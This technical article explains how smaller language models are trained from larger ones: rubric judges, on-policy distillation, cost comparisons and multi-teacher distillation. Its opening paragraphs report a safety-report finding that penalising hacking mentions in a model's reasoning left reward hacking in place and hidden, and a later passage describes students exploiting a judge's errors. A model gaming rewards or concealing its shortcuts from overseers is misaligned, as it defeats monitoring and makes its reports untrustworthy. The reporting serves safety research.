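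*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model. The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61 percent refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. If those features are a fair measure, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have grown from 11 to 46, while those it did would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

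In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed about constant. So the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions, though the quoted comparison does not show whether the penalty also caused the rise in hacking. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Mistral's procedure avoids the problem in its final stage by removing the reasoning before the answer goes to the preference model.

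### Whether a student can outgrow its judge

A judge can be smaller than the student it trains. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge successfully trained a student more than twice its size. Checking one criterion is easier than writing a whole answer, and the judge already had guidance from GPT-4o on what to look for. A large model can therefore make much of its contribution before training, by writing criteria or labeling examples, and a small judge can then score answers millions of times.

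Size is also a poor guide to a judge's quality. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges on the untrained student's answers to medical questions. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier panel on 90.4 percent of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1 percent. Qwen3-30B-A3B, although larger than GPT-OSS-20B, agreed on only 61.9 percent because it was far too lenient. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) also found that a 4-billion-parameter student's scores varied substantially when they changed only the judge. Averaging several judges did not beat the best single judge, but an ensemble beat it by giving confident judges more weight and leaving out answers on which the judges disagreed.

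But a test on fixed answers can make a judge look safer than it is. Before the student was trained, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about 10 percent of the medical criteria, but during training up to 65 percent of the new credits it gave were wrong. The two figures count different things, but we should expect some increase because training favours whatever the judge accepts, including its mistakes. The same pattern appeared with students of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so it does not depend on the student being small.

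A judge can also become less useful as the student improves, even if the student isn't exploiting its errors. If the judge gives nearly every answer full marks, the rewards in a group hardly differ and provide little training signal. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is why their 4- and 8-billion-parameter probes trained weaker students than the 1.7-billion-parameter one, despite agreeing more closely with GPT-4o.

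Developers can watch for the point where a judge stops being useful. Mahmoud and colleagues had the student write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the student learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Changes in the gap closely tracked the frontier panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and with the weak judge the gap stopped narrowing partway through training. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training or switch to a stronger judge, without paying for frontier models at every check.

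A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes for the student to exploit, but it still applies the rubric it is given and returns one score for the whole answer. A larger model's token probabilities can provide a reward for each token.

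## On-policy distillation, in which the smaller model writes and the larger one grades

In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, and the teacher's probabilities provide a separate reward for each token.

### How errors compound

A student model that trains only on a teacher's text practises continuing that text, but in use it has to continue its own. After it makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, the text no longer resembles its training data, so further mistakes become more likely.

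Suppose a student has a 0.1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step and, in the worst case, gets every step after its first mistake wrong too. It will average about 5 wrong steps over 100 steps and about 19 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. A student that recovered immediately after each mistake would average 0.1 wrong steps over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the remedy to DAgger, a method that Stéphane Ross and colleagues published in 2011 for programs that learn by copying an expert. The learner acts, the expert says what to do in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. This helps only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

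Two methods from 2023 applied the idea to language models. GKD lets the developer choose how much of the training text the student writes and which divergence compares the two models. MiniLLM minimises the reverse KL over whole answers, so it also accounts for how each token affects the rest of the answer.

### One training step

The most common version needs only one number from the teacher for each token. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

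```
repeat for each training step:
    draw a batch of prompts
    for each prompt:
        answer    = student writes an answer, sampling each token
        s         = student's log-probability for each token in answer
        t         = teacher's log-probability for each token in answer
        advantage = t - s          (one number per token, held constant)
    update the student:
        raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage
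        lower the probability of tokens with a negative advantage
```

The teacher grades the student's finished answer in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the same text. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), grading with three fixed models instead of one lengthened a training step by only 20 percent, from 868 to 1,043 seconds, because generating the student's answers took most of the time.

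The advantage in the pseudocode comes from minimising the reverse KL at each position, Σ q(j) × ln( q(j) / p(j) ), where *p* is again the teacher's probability and *q* the student's.

Changing the student's weights affects this sum in two ways, through the factor q(j) in front and through the q(j) inside the logarithm. The effects inside the logarithm cancel out, because the probabilities always add up to 1. If g(j) is the change in the weights that raises ln q(j) fastest, the direction that reduces the reverse KL is:

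Σ q(j) × [ ln p(j) − ln q(j) ] × g(j)

The student already draws token *j* with probability q(j), so the software can use only the drawn token instead of computing the whole sum. The bracketed term is that token's advantage. A single draw gives a rough estimate, but the estimates average out to the right direction. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that using the drawn token alone worked about as well as comparing the student's 64 most probable tokens.

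The formula treats each position separately. An exact calculation for the whole answer would also grade each token on the disagreements that follow it, as MiniLLM does. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that including later disagreements did not improve results.

### A five-token example

Suppose the student must calculate the price of three $8 tickets with $5 off the total. It writes "3 × 8 + 5", which gives 29 instead of 19. The probabilities below are invented.

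| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage from the teacher | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 | −0.58 |
| × | 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.03 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.01 | −0.58 |
| + | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 | −0.58 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | +0.01 | −0.58 |

The last column assumes that two of the student's eight attempts were right. GRPO penalises even the three correct tokens at the start. The teacher's probabilities single out the plus sign. They do not penalise the final "5", because it is the natural next token after "3 × 8 +".

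Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a real answer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The 235-billion-parameter teacher heavily penalized tokens that began misleading lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed from that reasoning.

Song and Zheng explain that penalizing one token raises the logits of the others in proportion to the student's current probabilities, so the penalty does not indicate which token the student should write instead. If the student in the example gives the minus sign a probability of 0.35, the penalty raises its logit by 3.40 × 0.35 = 1.19 times the learning rate. If the student gives it a probability of only 0.001, the increase is 0.003 times the learning rate. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's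 text first, so that it gives the teacher's preferred tokens a reasonable probability.

### One reward per token

Thinking Machines Lab compared the two kinds of feedback. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps. It then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model, which reached the same AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. The company estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation, because it also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches.

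The student and teacher were the same size and had the same starting point, so the difference came from the feedback. In a second test, the student trained on only one problem, writing 5,120 answers to it over 20 steps, and still came close to the teacher's AIME score. With reinforcement learning, a model trained repeatedly on one problem often just memorises the final answer.

The article attributes these results to the difference between searching for a strategy and learning one. Reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to find a strategy that works. Once a model has found one, another model can learn it without repeating the search.

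Thinking Machines Lab also calls the reward "unhackable", since a low reverse KL always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's text. The student can't raise its reward by padding its answers, as it can with a weak rubric judge. But the teacher can assign high probability to bad text too. If a student gets stuck repeating a sentence, the teacher may also predict the next repetition, which keeps the reverse KL low.

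### Cost compared with reinforcement learning

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the best-known comparison of compute use. Alibaba trained six smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, in two phases. The models first learned from text that larger models had written, with and without visible reasoning. They then wrote their own answers and learned to match the logits of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters.

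To test the second phase, Alibaba took one 8-billion-parameter model that had completed the first phase and continued its training in two ways, using only mathematics and programming questions.

| | After the first phase | With reinforcement learning | With on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
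| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| Additional GPU hours | | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the GPU hours. The comparison is fairer than most because both copies started from the same checkpoint. But it covers only one model size and one reinforcement learning recipe, and Alibaba does not show whether a shorter run would have scored nearly as well.

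The report also concludes that distillation expands what the student can do, because it raised the share of AIME problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. That share rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent on the 2024 test and from 83.3 to 86.7 percent on the 2025 test, while reinforcement learning changed neither. Each test has 30 problems, so each gain amounts to one more problem solved.

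To replicate the result, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 examples from the OpenThoughts3 dataset, which brought it to 60 percent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70 percent. The article compares this with continued fine-tuning on a total of 2 million examples.

| Additional training from 60 percent | AIME 2024 | Teacher's operations | Student's operations |
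|---|---|---|---|
| More fine-tuning | About 70 (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 70 | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation takes about a ninth of the computation of training on the teacher's text if that text already exists, and about a thirtieth if the developer has to generate it. These figures leave out the first 400,000 examples, which both methods need. With those included, distillation takes between a fifth and a third of the computation.

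Thinking Machines Lab did not run the longer fine-tuning, and it took its reinforcement learning figures from Alibaba. It calculated the teacher's compute for Qwen3-32B but actually used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. The student therefore learned to match an existing model of its own size. The experiment is evidence that the algorithm is efficient, but it does not test distilling a larger model into a smaller one.

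### What the savings leave out

None of these comparisons includes the compute used to train the teacher. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with the 70-step teacher, reinforcement learning and distillation together used more compute than reinforcement learning alone, so distillation would have saved nothing for a developer who wanted only that one model.

As in pre-training, training a teacher is worthwhile when it has other uses or when several students share it. By Alibaba's figures, distilling a student takes 16,120 fewer GPU hours than training it with reinforcement learning. Alibaba does not publish how many GPU hours its teachers' reinforcement learning took. If it took four times as many as the small model's, or 71,680, distillation would use fewer GPU hours overall starting with the fifth student of this size.

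The advantage over reinforcement learning may also depend on the task. In *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2026) distilled Xiaomi's 12-billion-parameter translation model into students with 1 and 4 billion parameters. They compared these with models of the same sizes that were trained with reinforcement learning and then had their weights averaged with the starting model's. On a set of translations from English, the distilled model scored 77.7 against 79.0 at 1 billion parameters, and 85.4 against 85.9 at 4 billion.

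The test slightly favours reinforcement learning, because the program that scored the translations also supplied half of the reward. Still, a reward that grades every translation on a continuous scale gives a model more information than a pass or fail, so the teacher may have had less to add than in mathematics.

### When a stronger teacher does not help

A teacher can score far higher than the student and still teach it nothing. Li and colleagues tested this with three related models. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B on the same kind of reasoning traces from R1. Other researchers then improved the smaller model with reinforcement learning to produce JustRL-1.5B. In mathematics, R1-Distill-7B scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, and both score far above R1-Distill-1.5B.

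| Student | Teacher | Result of on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Closed more than 80% of the gap to the teacher |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | No improvement |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Fell back to its level before reinforcement learning |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Fell back to about the same level |

Li and colleagues call the experiments in the last two rows reverse distillation. Unsurprisingly, JustRL-1.5B lost its gains when it learned to imitate its own earlier version. It also lost them with the larger teacher, even though that teacher scored higher than the student. On text that the student writes, the two DeepSeek models seem to give high probability to nearly the same tokens, so the larger one's extra ability hardly affects its grades.

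Li and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation needs two conditions. The first is that teacher and student reason in compatible ways. The researchers measure this by the share of the two models' most probable tokens that match. This overlap rose from about 72 to 91 percent in successful runs but barely changed in failed ones. A 1.7-billion-parameter base model also learned more from a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained from a similar base model than from an equally capable teacher with a different style.

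Second, the teacher needs to have learned something that the student's training did not cover. After further reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model became a useful teacher for the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

The second condition matters most for downscaling, because it suggests that this method transfers what a teacher learned in later training rather than the benefits of its size. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments that isolate the difference between two models and pass it to a third. Differences due to fine-tuning or reinforcement learning transferred consistently, while those due to size alone transferred weakly or not at all. Alibaba's result fits this, since its large teachers had been through reinforcement learning that the small students had not.

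It is less clear why a larger teacher's grades fail. Li and colleagues found that both teachers of R1-Distill-1.5B gave correct answers higher rewards than wrong ones, with about equal reliability. They suggest that the larger teacher's corrections at different tokens change the smaller model's weights in conflicting directions and partly cancel out.

In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students and got the same result. They also found that teachers trained with reinforcement learning made their strongest corrections at the starts of sentences and at decisions about how to proceed, while larger teachers without that training concentrated theirs on technical content, such as digits and mathematical facts. A small student can probably learn when to check its work more easily than it can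 learn new facts.

### Preparing the student

Fine-tuning on the teacher's text can fix a mismatch in reasoning style. Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before starting on-policy distillation. Throughout training, it outperformed a copy that had skipped the fine-tuning, and it finished well ahead.

Fine-tuning on the teacher's text first can be valuable even if it does not raise the student's score. Hong and colleagues describe students that began to produce incoherent text during on-policy distillation. The students had learned to imitate the teacher at each position, for example by starting to check a result, but they could not complete these steps. Their next answers were so confused that the teacher's grades gave little useful guidance. After enough fine-tuning on the teacher's text, on-policy distillation brought substantial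 gains, although the fine-tuning alone had barely changed the students' accuracy.

The prompts matter too. On the same mathematics problems, Li and colleagues got better results when they worded the instruction as it had been worded in the teacher's training. Reusing the teacher's training problems also helped, but it made the student's answers less varied, so they recommend mixing in other problems.

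### Long answers

The teacher's grades become less reliable as an answer gets longer, because the text looks less and less like the teacher's own. Li and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B with limits from 500 to 15,000 tokens per answer. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late in the run. In the 15,000-token run, the instability began at the ends of answers and spread towards their beginnings.

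Li and colleagues also took student answers longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at different points and let the teacher finish them. When the cut came after 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. When it came after 16,000 tokens, the difference was only 2 points. They therefore doubt that the method will extend well to very long reasoning or to agents that work over many turns.

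Bad grading is only part of the reason for the decline. After 16,000 tokens, a solution may be nearly finished, and even a perfect teacher would have little left to change. Alibaba used on-policy distillation successfully for models that reason at length, but it does not say how long their training answers were.

One response is to grade only the beginning of each answer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found in *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* that the training signal is stronger early in an answer. Stopping the student there also saves much of its writing time. This works because the teacher can grade an unfinished answer, whereas a program that checks the final result needs the whole attempt. But grading the first few turns would not help an agent that makes its decisive mistake on the fortieth.

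### How little the student needs from each grade

*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (Lin, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the teacher's exact probabilities matter, since they may be unreliable. The experiment replaced the advantage with +1 if the teacher gave a token a higher probability than the student did, and with −1 if the teacher gave it a lower one. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests or three programming tests.

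| Student and teacher | Student before | Ordinary method | Only +1 or −1 | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, from a version trained further in mathematics | 42.0 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, from a version trained further in mathematics | 11.3 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B base, from a trained Qwen3-4B base | 17.3 | 21.2 | 22.2 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, from a version trained further in programming | 51.5 | 55.4 | 55.2 | 60.9 |

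Using only the sign of the advantage worked about as well as using the full advantage. Lin and colleagues explain that the student keeps returning to similar positions, and the sign flips as soon as the student's probability passes the teacher's. A thermostat similarly controls a room's temperature by only switching the heating on or off.

Most tokens were also unnecessary. For the first pair in the table, Lin and colleagues rewarded only tokens to which the teacher gave more than 2.2 times the student's probability. These were fewer than 1.5 percent of all tokens, yet the student reached 64.5. When they reversed the direction for tokens on which the models strongly disagreed, training failed.

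Only one of their seven pairs had a teacher larger than the student, so the evidence for downscaling is limited. In that pair, the third row of the table, the student closed 36 percent of the gap to its teacher with the sign alone, compared with 96 percent in the first pair.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Ordinary on-policy distillation stops pushing the student once it matches the teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, tried to go further by introducing a third model, the reference, which is usually the student before training. Write *r* for the reference's probability of a token. The ordinary advantage can then be split into a reward and a penalty for drifting from the reference:

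ln p − ln q = (ln p − ln r) − (ln q − ln r)

The reward is highest for tokens that the teacher prefers more strongly than the reference does. Yang and colleagues multiply it by a factor λ, which gives a new advantage:

Advantage = λ × (ln p − ln r) − (ln q − ln r)

When λ is 1, this is ordinary on-policy distillation. When λ is greater than 1, the advantage reaches zero only after the student has moved past the teacher, in the direction from the reference to the teacher. Suppose the reference gives "river", "lake" and "spoon" probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the teacher gives them 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. With λ at 1.25, the student's target becomes about 0.612, 0.384 and 0.004, so the student learns to give "spoon" even less probability than the teacher does.

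In one experiment, the student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning in mathematics. The teacher averaged 46.0 on four competition tests. The student reached 46.5 with ordinary distillation and 48.0 with λ set to 1.25. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9, so extra training alone does not explain the student's lead. Setting λ to 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the scores.

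Extrapolation helped when the teacher was much larger, but the students remained well behind the teacher. The next table shows average scores on the same four tests, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher.

| | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the teacher's text | 13.5 | 35.1 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.1 | 42.6 |
| On-policy distillation with λ = 1.25 | 25.4 | 45.3 |
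| Teacher | 59.7 | 59.7 |

On-policy distillation beat fine-tuning on the teacher's text by 7.5 to 9.6 points, which was more than extrapolation added. Extrapolation worked better when the reference model was the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning, because the reward then isolated what that training had changed. Few companies publish this earlier version.

A small student can outperform a much larger teacher on a narrow task if it also receives rewards for correct answers. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter student that learned to solve logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Its 8-billion-parameter teacher solved 64.5 percent of them. With ordinary on-policy distillation, training collapsed midway and the student never caught up.

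The new method checks the answers with a program and uses the teacher to strengthen the part of the resulting update that agrees with what the teacher had learned. The student trained this way outperformed the teacher. But the teacher had received only 105 steps of training on the puzzles, and might soon have improved beyond that level with more.

### Carrying a small model's training into a larger one

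The same idea can work in the opposite direction, from a small model to a larger one. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, start from the fact that reinforcement learning is cheaper on a small model. They train the small model, compare it with its earlier version, and transfer only the change. For each token that the larger model writes, the reward is:

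Reward = ln(small model's probability after training) − ln(small model's probability before training)

A property of reinforcement learning justifies this formula. If training includes a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model, the best possible model gives each answer its original probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of the ratio of new to original probability therefore equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt.

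Suppose training raised the small model's probability of starting to check its work from 0.10 to 0.20, while the larger model's probability is already 0.50. Ordinary distillation from the small model would produce an advantage of ln(0.20 / 0.50) = −0.92 and make the larger model check less. The new method, Direct-OPD, would instead give a reward of ln(0.20 / 0.10) = +0.69 and make the larger model check more. A separate penalty keeps the larger model close to its starting point.

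Feng and colleagues used R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B as the earlier and later versions. JustRL-1.5B scored 51.3 on AIME 2024 and 37.5 on AIME 2025.

| Student | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

The two larger students improved even though they had scored higher than the small model at the start. When R1-Distill-7B learned to imitate JustRL-1.5B directly, its score on AIME 2024 fell to about 50.

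The paper emphasises that the transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took only four hours on eight A100 chips. That leaves out the small model's reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison, Feng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B themselves and transferred the result to R1-Distill-7B. If all the reinforcement learning ran on 32 chips, the costs were:

- Reinforcement learning on the 1.5B model: 160 hours × 32 chips = 5,120 GPU hours
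- Transfer to the 7B model: 4 hours × 8 chips = 32 GPU hours
- Reinforcement learning directly on the 7B model: 320 hours × 32 chips = 10,240 GPU hours

The full route therefore takes about half as much compute as training the larger model directly, and it reached higher accuracy after the same number of reinforcement learning steps. The saving grows if a developer transfers the same change to several larger models.

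Direct-OPD needs careful tuning, since the best strength for the drift penalty differed between pairs of models. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer worked better than training on 6,000, probably because the two small models are less reliable further into a larger model's text. The largest student had 7 billion parameters, so it remains unclear whether a small model's training could improve a frontier model.

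### A model as its own teacher

A developer without a stronger model can use the student as its own teacher by giving one copy a hint. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the student attempts a problem, and a copy that can see the correct solution grades each token. Other versions use a demonstration or an error message as the hint. Song and Zheng call such hints privileged information, because the student will not have them when people use it.

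In the ticket problem, a copy given "3 × 8 − 5 = 19" would assign the plus sign a low probability, even if the same model would have written it without the hint. The copy's probabilities provide a reward for each token without a larger model. The developer still needs solutions or some other feedback, and the copy must be able to use them to find where the attempt went wrong. A copy that already has the answer also has little need to double-check, so the student may learn to check its work less often.

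An earlier version of a model can also restore abilities that later training damaged. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of its internal documents and ordinary conversations. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18 to 36 percent, but its score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general conversations. Instruction following recovered to 83 percent, and the score on the documents rose further, to 41. A developer can also use several teachers at once, each grading the subject in which it performs best.

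## Combining several specialised models into one

A company can also scale down by replacing many models with one. It trains several copies of a model, each in a different subject, and distils them all into a single model. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out that the teachers are usually the same size as the student and teach well because they are specialised. The company therefore has fewer models to serve, but generating each token takes as much compute as before.

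Combining the specialists mostly saves memory. Ten specialists the size of V4-Pro would have 16 trillion parameters in total, while one combined model has 1.6 trillion. With separate specialists, the company would also have to send each request to the right one, and some requests, such as writing a program to solve a physics problem, need two at once. Hinton and colleagues had the same goal for their image specialists in 2015.

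### Skills that interfere with each other

Reinforcement learning in one subject can erode skills gained in another, which is a drawback of the simpler approach of training one model in every subject. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi and Peking University, measured this in *MOPD*. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters first to follow instructions, then in mathematics and finally in software repair. Its mathematics scores fell during the software stage, and it finished with only 57 percent of the improvement that a mathematics specialist had made.

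Training on all subjects at once avoids the problem of order, but the subjects can still push the same weights in conflicting directions. Another option is to train separate specialists and combine their weights directly:

Combined weights = starting weights + Σ c_d × (weights of specialist d − starting weights)

The coefficient c_d sets how much of each specialist's change to keep. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, the mathematics specialist moves it to 0.56 and the programming specialist moves it to 0.48. Coefficients of 1/2 give the average of the two specialists' values, 0.52, and coefficients of 1 give 0.54. The calculation takes minutes and needs no training, but one specialist's change can partly cancel another's.

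Multi-teacher on-policy distillation combines the specialists' behaviour instead. The student writes an answer, and the specialist for that subject provides a reward for each token through the probabilities it assigns. Ma and colleagues compared this method with the alternatives. In the table, 0 is the score of the shared starting model and 100 is the specialist's score in its own subject.

| Method | Mathematics | Following instructions | Software repair | Average |
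|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the weights | 40 | 33 | 25 | 33 |
| Weights combined with tuned coefficients | 73 | 100 | 84 | 86 |
| Reinforcement learning, one subject after another | 57 | 98 | 78 | 78 |
| Reinforcement learning, all subjects mixed | 89 | 91 | 84 | 88 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 81 | 101 | 65 | 82 |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 91 | 95 | 95 | 94 |

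A plain average of three specialists keeps only a third of each one's change, which may be why it recovered about a third of the improvement. Distillation's lead over mixed reinforcement learning comes mainly from software repair, where distillation solved 50.4 percent of the 500 test problems and mixed reinforcement learning solved 48.8 percent, a difference of eight problems.

Distillation reached its best level in instruction following and software repair after 25,000 to 30,000 examples per subject, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000. These counts exclude the examples used to train the specialists. Training specialists separately also lets teams work in parallel and limits the effect of a failed run to one specialist.

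### How DeepSeek combines its specialists

DeepSeek ended V3.2's training with reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects. For V4, it replaced that stage entirely with distillation from more than ten teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the following steps:

1. DeepSeek fine-tunes a copy of the base model on data from one domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following.
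2. It trains that copy further with GRPO, using prompts and rewards from the same domain. It also trains separate specialists for short and long reasoning.
3. A single student writes answers to prompts from all the domains.
4. The specialists compute their probabilities for the student's text, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the remaining differences.

The student minimises a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences:

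Loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ specialist i)

DeepSeek usually sets the weight wᵢ according to how important it considers that specialist. For example, a mathematics specialist with a weight of 0.6 and a divergence of 0.10 contributes 0.06 to the loss, while a coding specialist with a weight of 0.4 and a divergence of 0.30 contributes 0.12. The aim is for the student to follow the mathematics specialist on mathematics and the coding specialist on code.

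DeepSeek computes each divergence over the whole vocabulary, not just the token the student drew. The earlier example of the spread-out student shows why this could matter. The student gives "river", "lake" and "spoon" probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, while the teacher gives them 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. With only the drawn token, the advantage is +0.41, +0.26 or −3.40, depending on the draw. Weighted by the student's probabilities, these average −0.78, the negative of the reverse KL, but no single draw is close to that value. Summing over the whole vocabulary gives the reverse KL of 0.78 every time.

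DeepSeek writes that the noise from using a single token at each position often makes training unstable, though Li and colleagues found that with one teacher, the drawn token worked about as well as the 64 most probable ones. The extra information from comparing several tokens may matter more for small students. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-reading model with 0.8 billion parameters that learned from five specialists with 4 billion each, although students and teachers are usually the same size. Comparing several likely tokens at each position gave better results than using the drawn token alone.

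### Hidden states in place of logits

Whole-vocabulary distillation produces too many logits to store, even on disk. DeepSeek therefore saves the teacher's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers its last layer produces at each position. During training, DeepSeek turns these into logits by applying the prediction head, the teacher's final block of weights.

Suppose that the hidden state has 7,000 numbers, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each number takes two bytes, and a batch contains 100 million tokens:

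- Storing the logits: 100 million × 100,000 × 2 bytes = 20 terabytes
- Storing the hidden states: 100 million × 7,000 × 2 bytes = 1.4 terabytes
- Recomputing the logits for one token: 2 × 7,000 × 100,000 = 1.4 billion operations

A full pass through V4-Pro takes about 98 billion operations per token, so in this example DeepSeek would cut storage by 93 percent and increase the teacher's computation by about 1.4 percent.

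Each teacher has its own prediction head, with 700 million weights in the example. DeepSeek sorts the training examples by teacher, so each chip loads every head only once per small batch and holds no more than one at a time. The teachers' full weights stay in shared storage until they are needed.

At Xiaomi, Ma and colleagues run each teacher model as a separate service and send it answers as soon as the student model finishes generating them. The teachers grade these answers while the student generates others, so grading adds almost no time.

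### Xiaomi's mixture of teachers and rewards

Xiaomi used this method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), it uses only the drawn token and adds the ordinary reward for a good final answer:

Advantage = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability) + α × advantage under GRPO

Here α sets the strength of the second term, which can reward a correct answer even when the teacher would have written something else. A teacher can be a model trained with reinforcement learning, a fine-tuned model, or the student's starting version.

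| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student beat its best teacher on eight of twelve tests. On BrowseComp, it closed less than a third of the gap to its teacher. It got worse at creative writing, even though its teacher for that task was its own starting version.

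The BrowseComp teacher was the only one in the comparison that Xiaomi had made by fine-tuning alone, which may explain the poor result. *TRAIN4MERGE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned teachers with teachers trained by reinforcement learning. On tasks in mobile apps, a 9-billion-parameter model started with a success rate of 17.7 percent. Fine-tuning raised this to 22.8 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 23.4 percent. Students of the same size then reached 19.9 percent with the fine-tuned teacher and 24.2 percent with the reinforcement-learning teacher. Reinforcement learning had moved the teacher's weights less far from the shared starting point, so that teacher's text was probably more like the student's. The pattern also held in visual reasoning and in finding items on a screen, though the differences between students there were under one percentage point.

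### Earlier stages as teachers

*GLM-5* (2026) describes training a single model in successive stages, with several rounds of reinforcement learning for different goals. Each round could weaken what the model had learned before, so the developers use distillation at the end to recover it. In this final stage, the model learns from versions of itself saved at the end of earlier stages, using prompts from those stages. Because these teachers grade each token, the developers no longer need a large group of answers to each prompt. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that neither DeepSeek nor GLM-5's developers compared their method with the other's.

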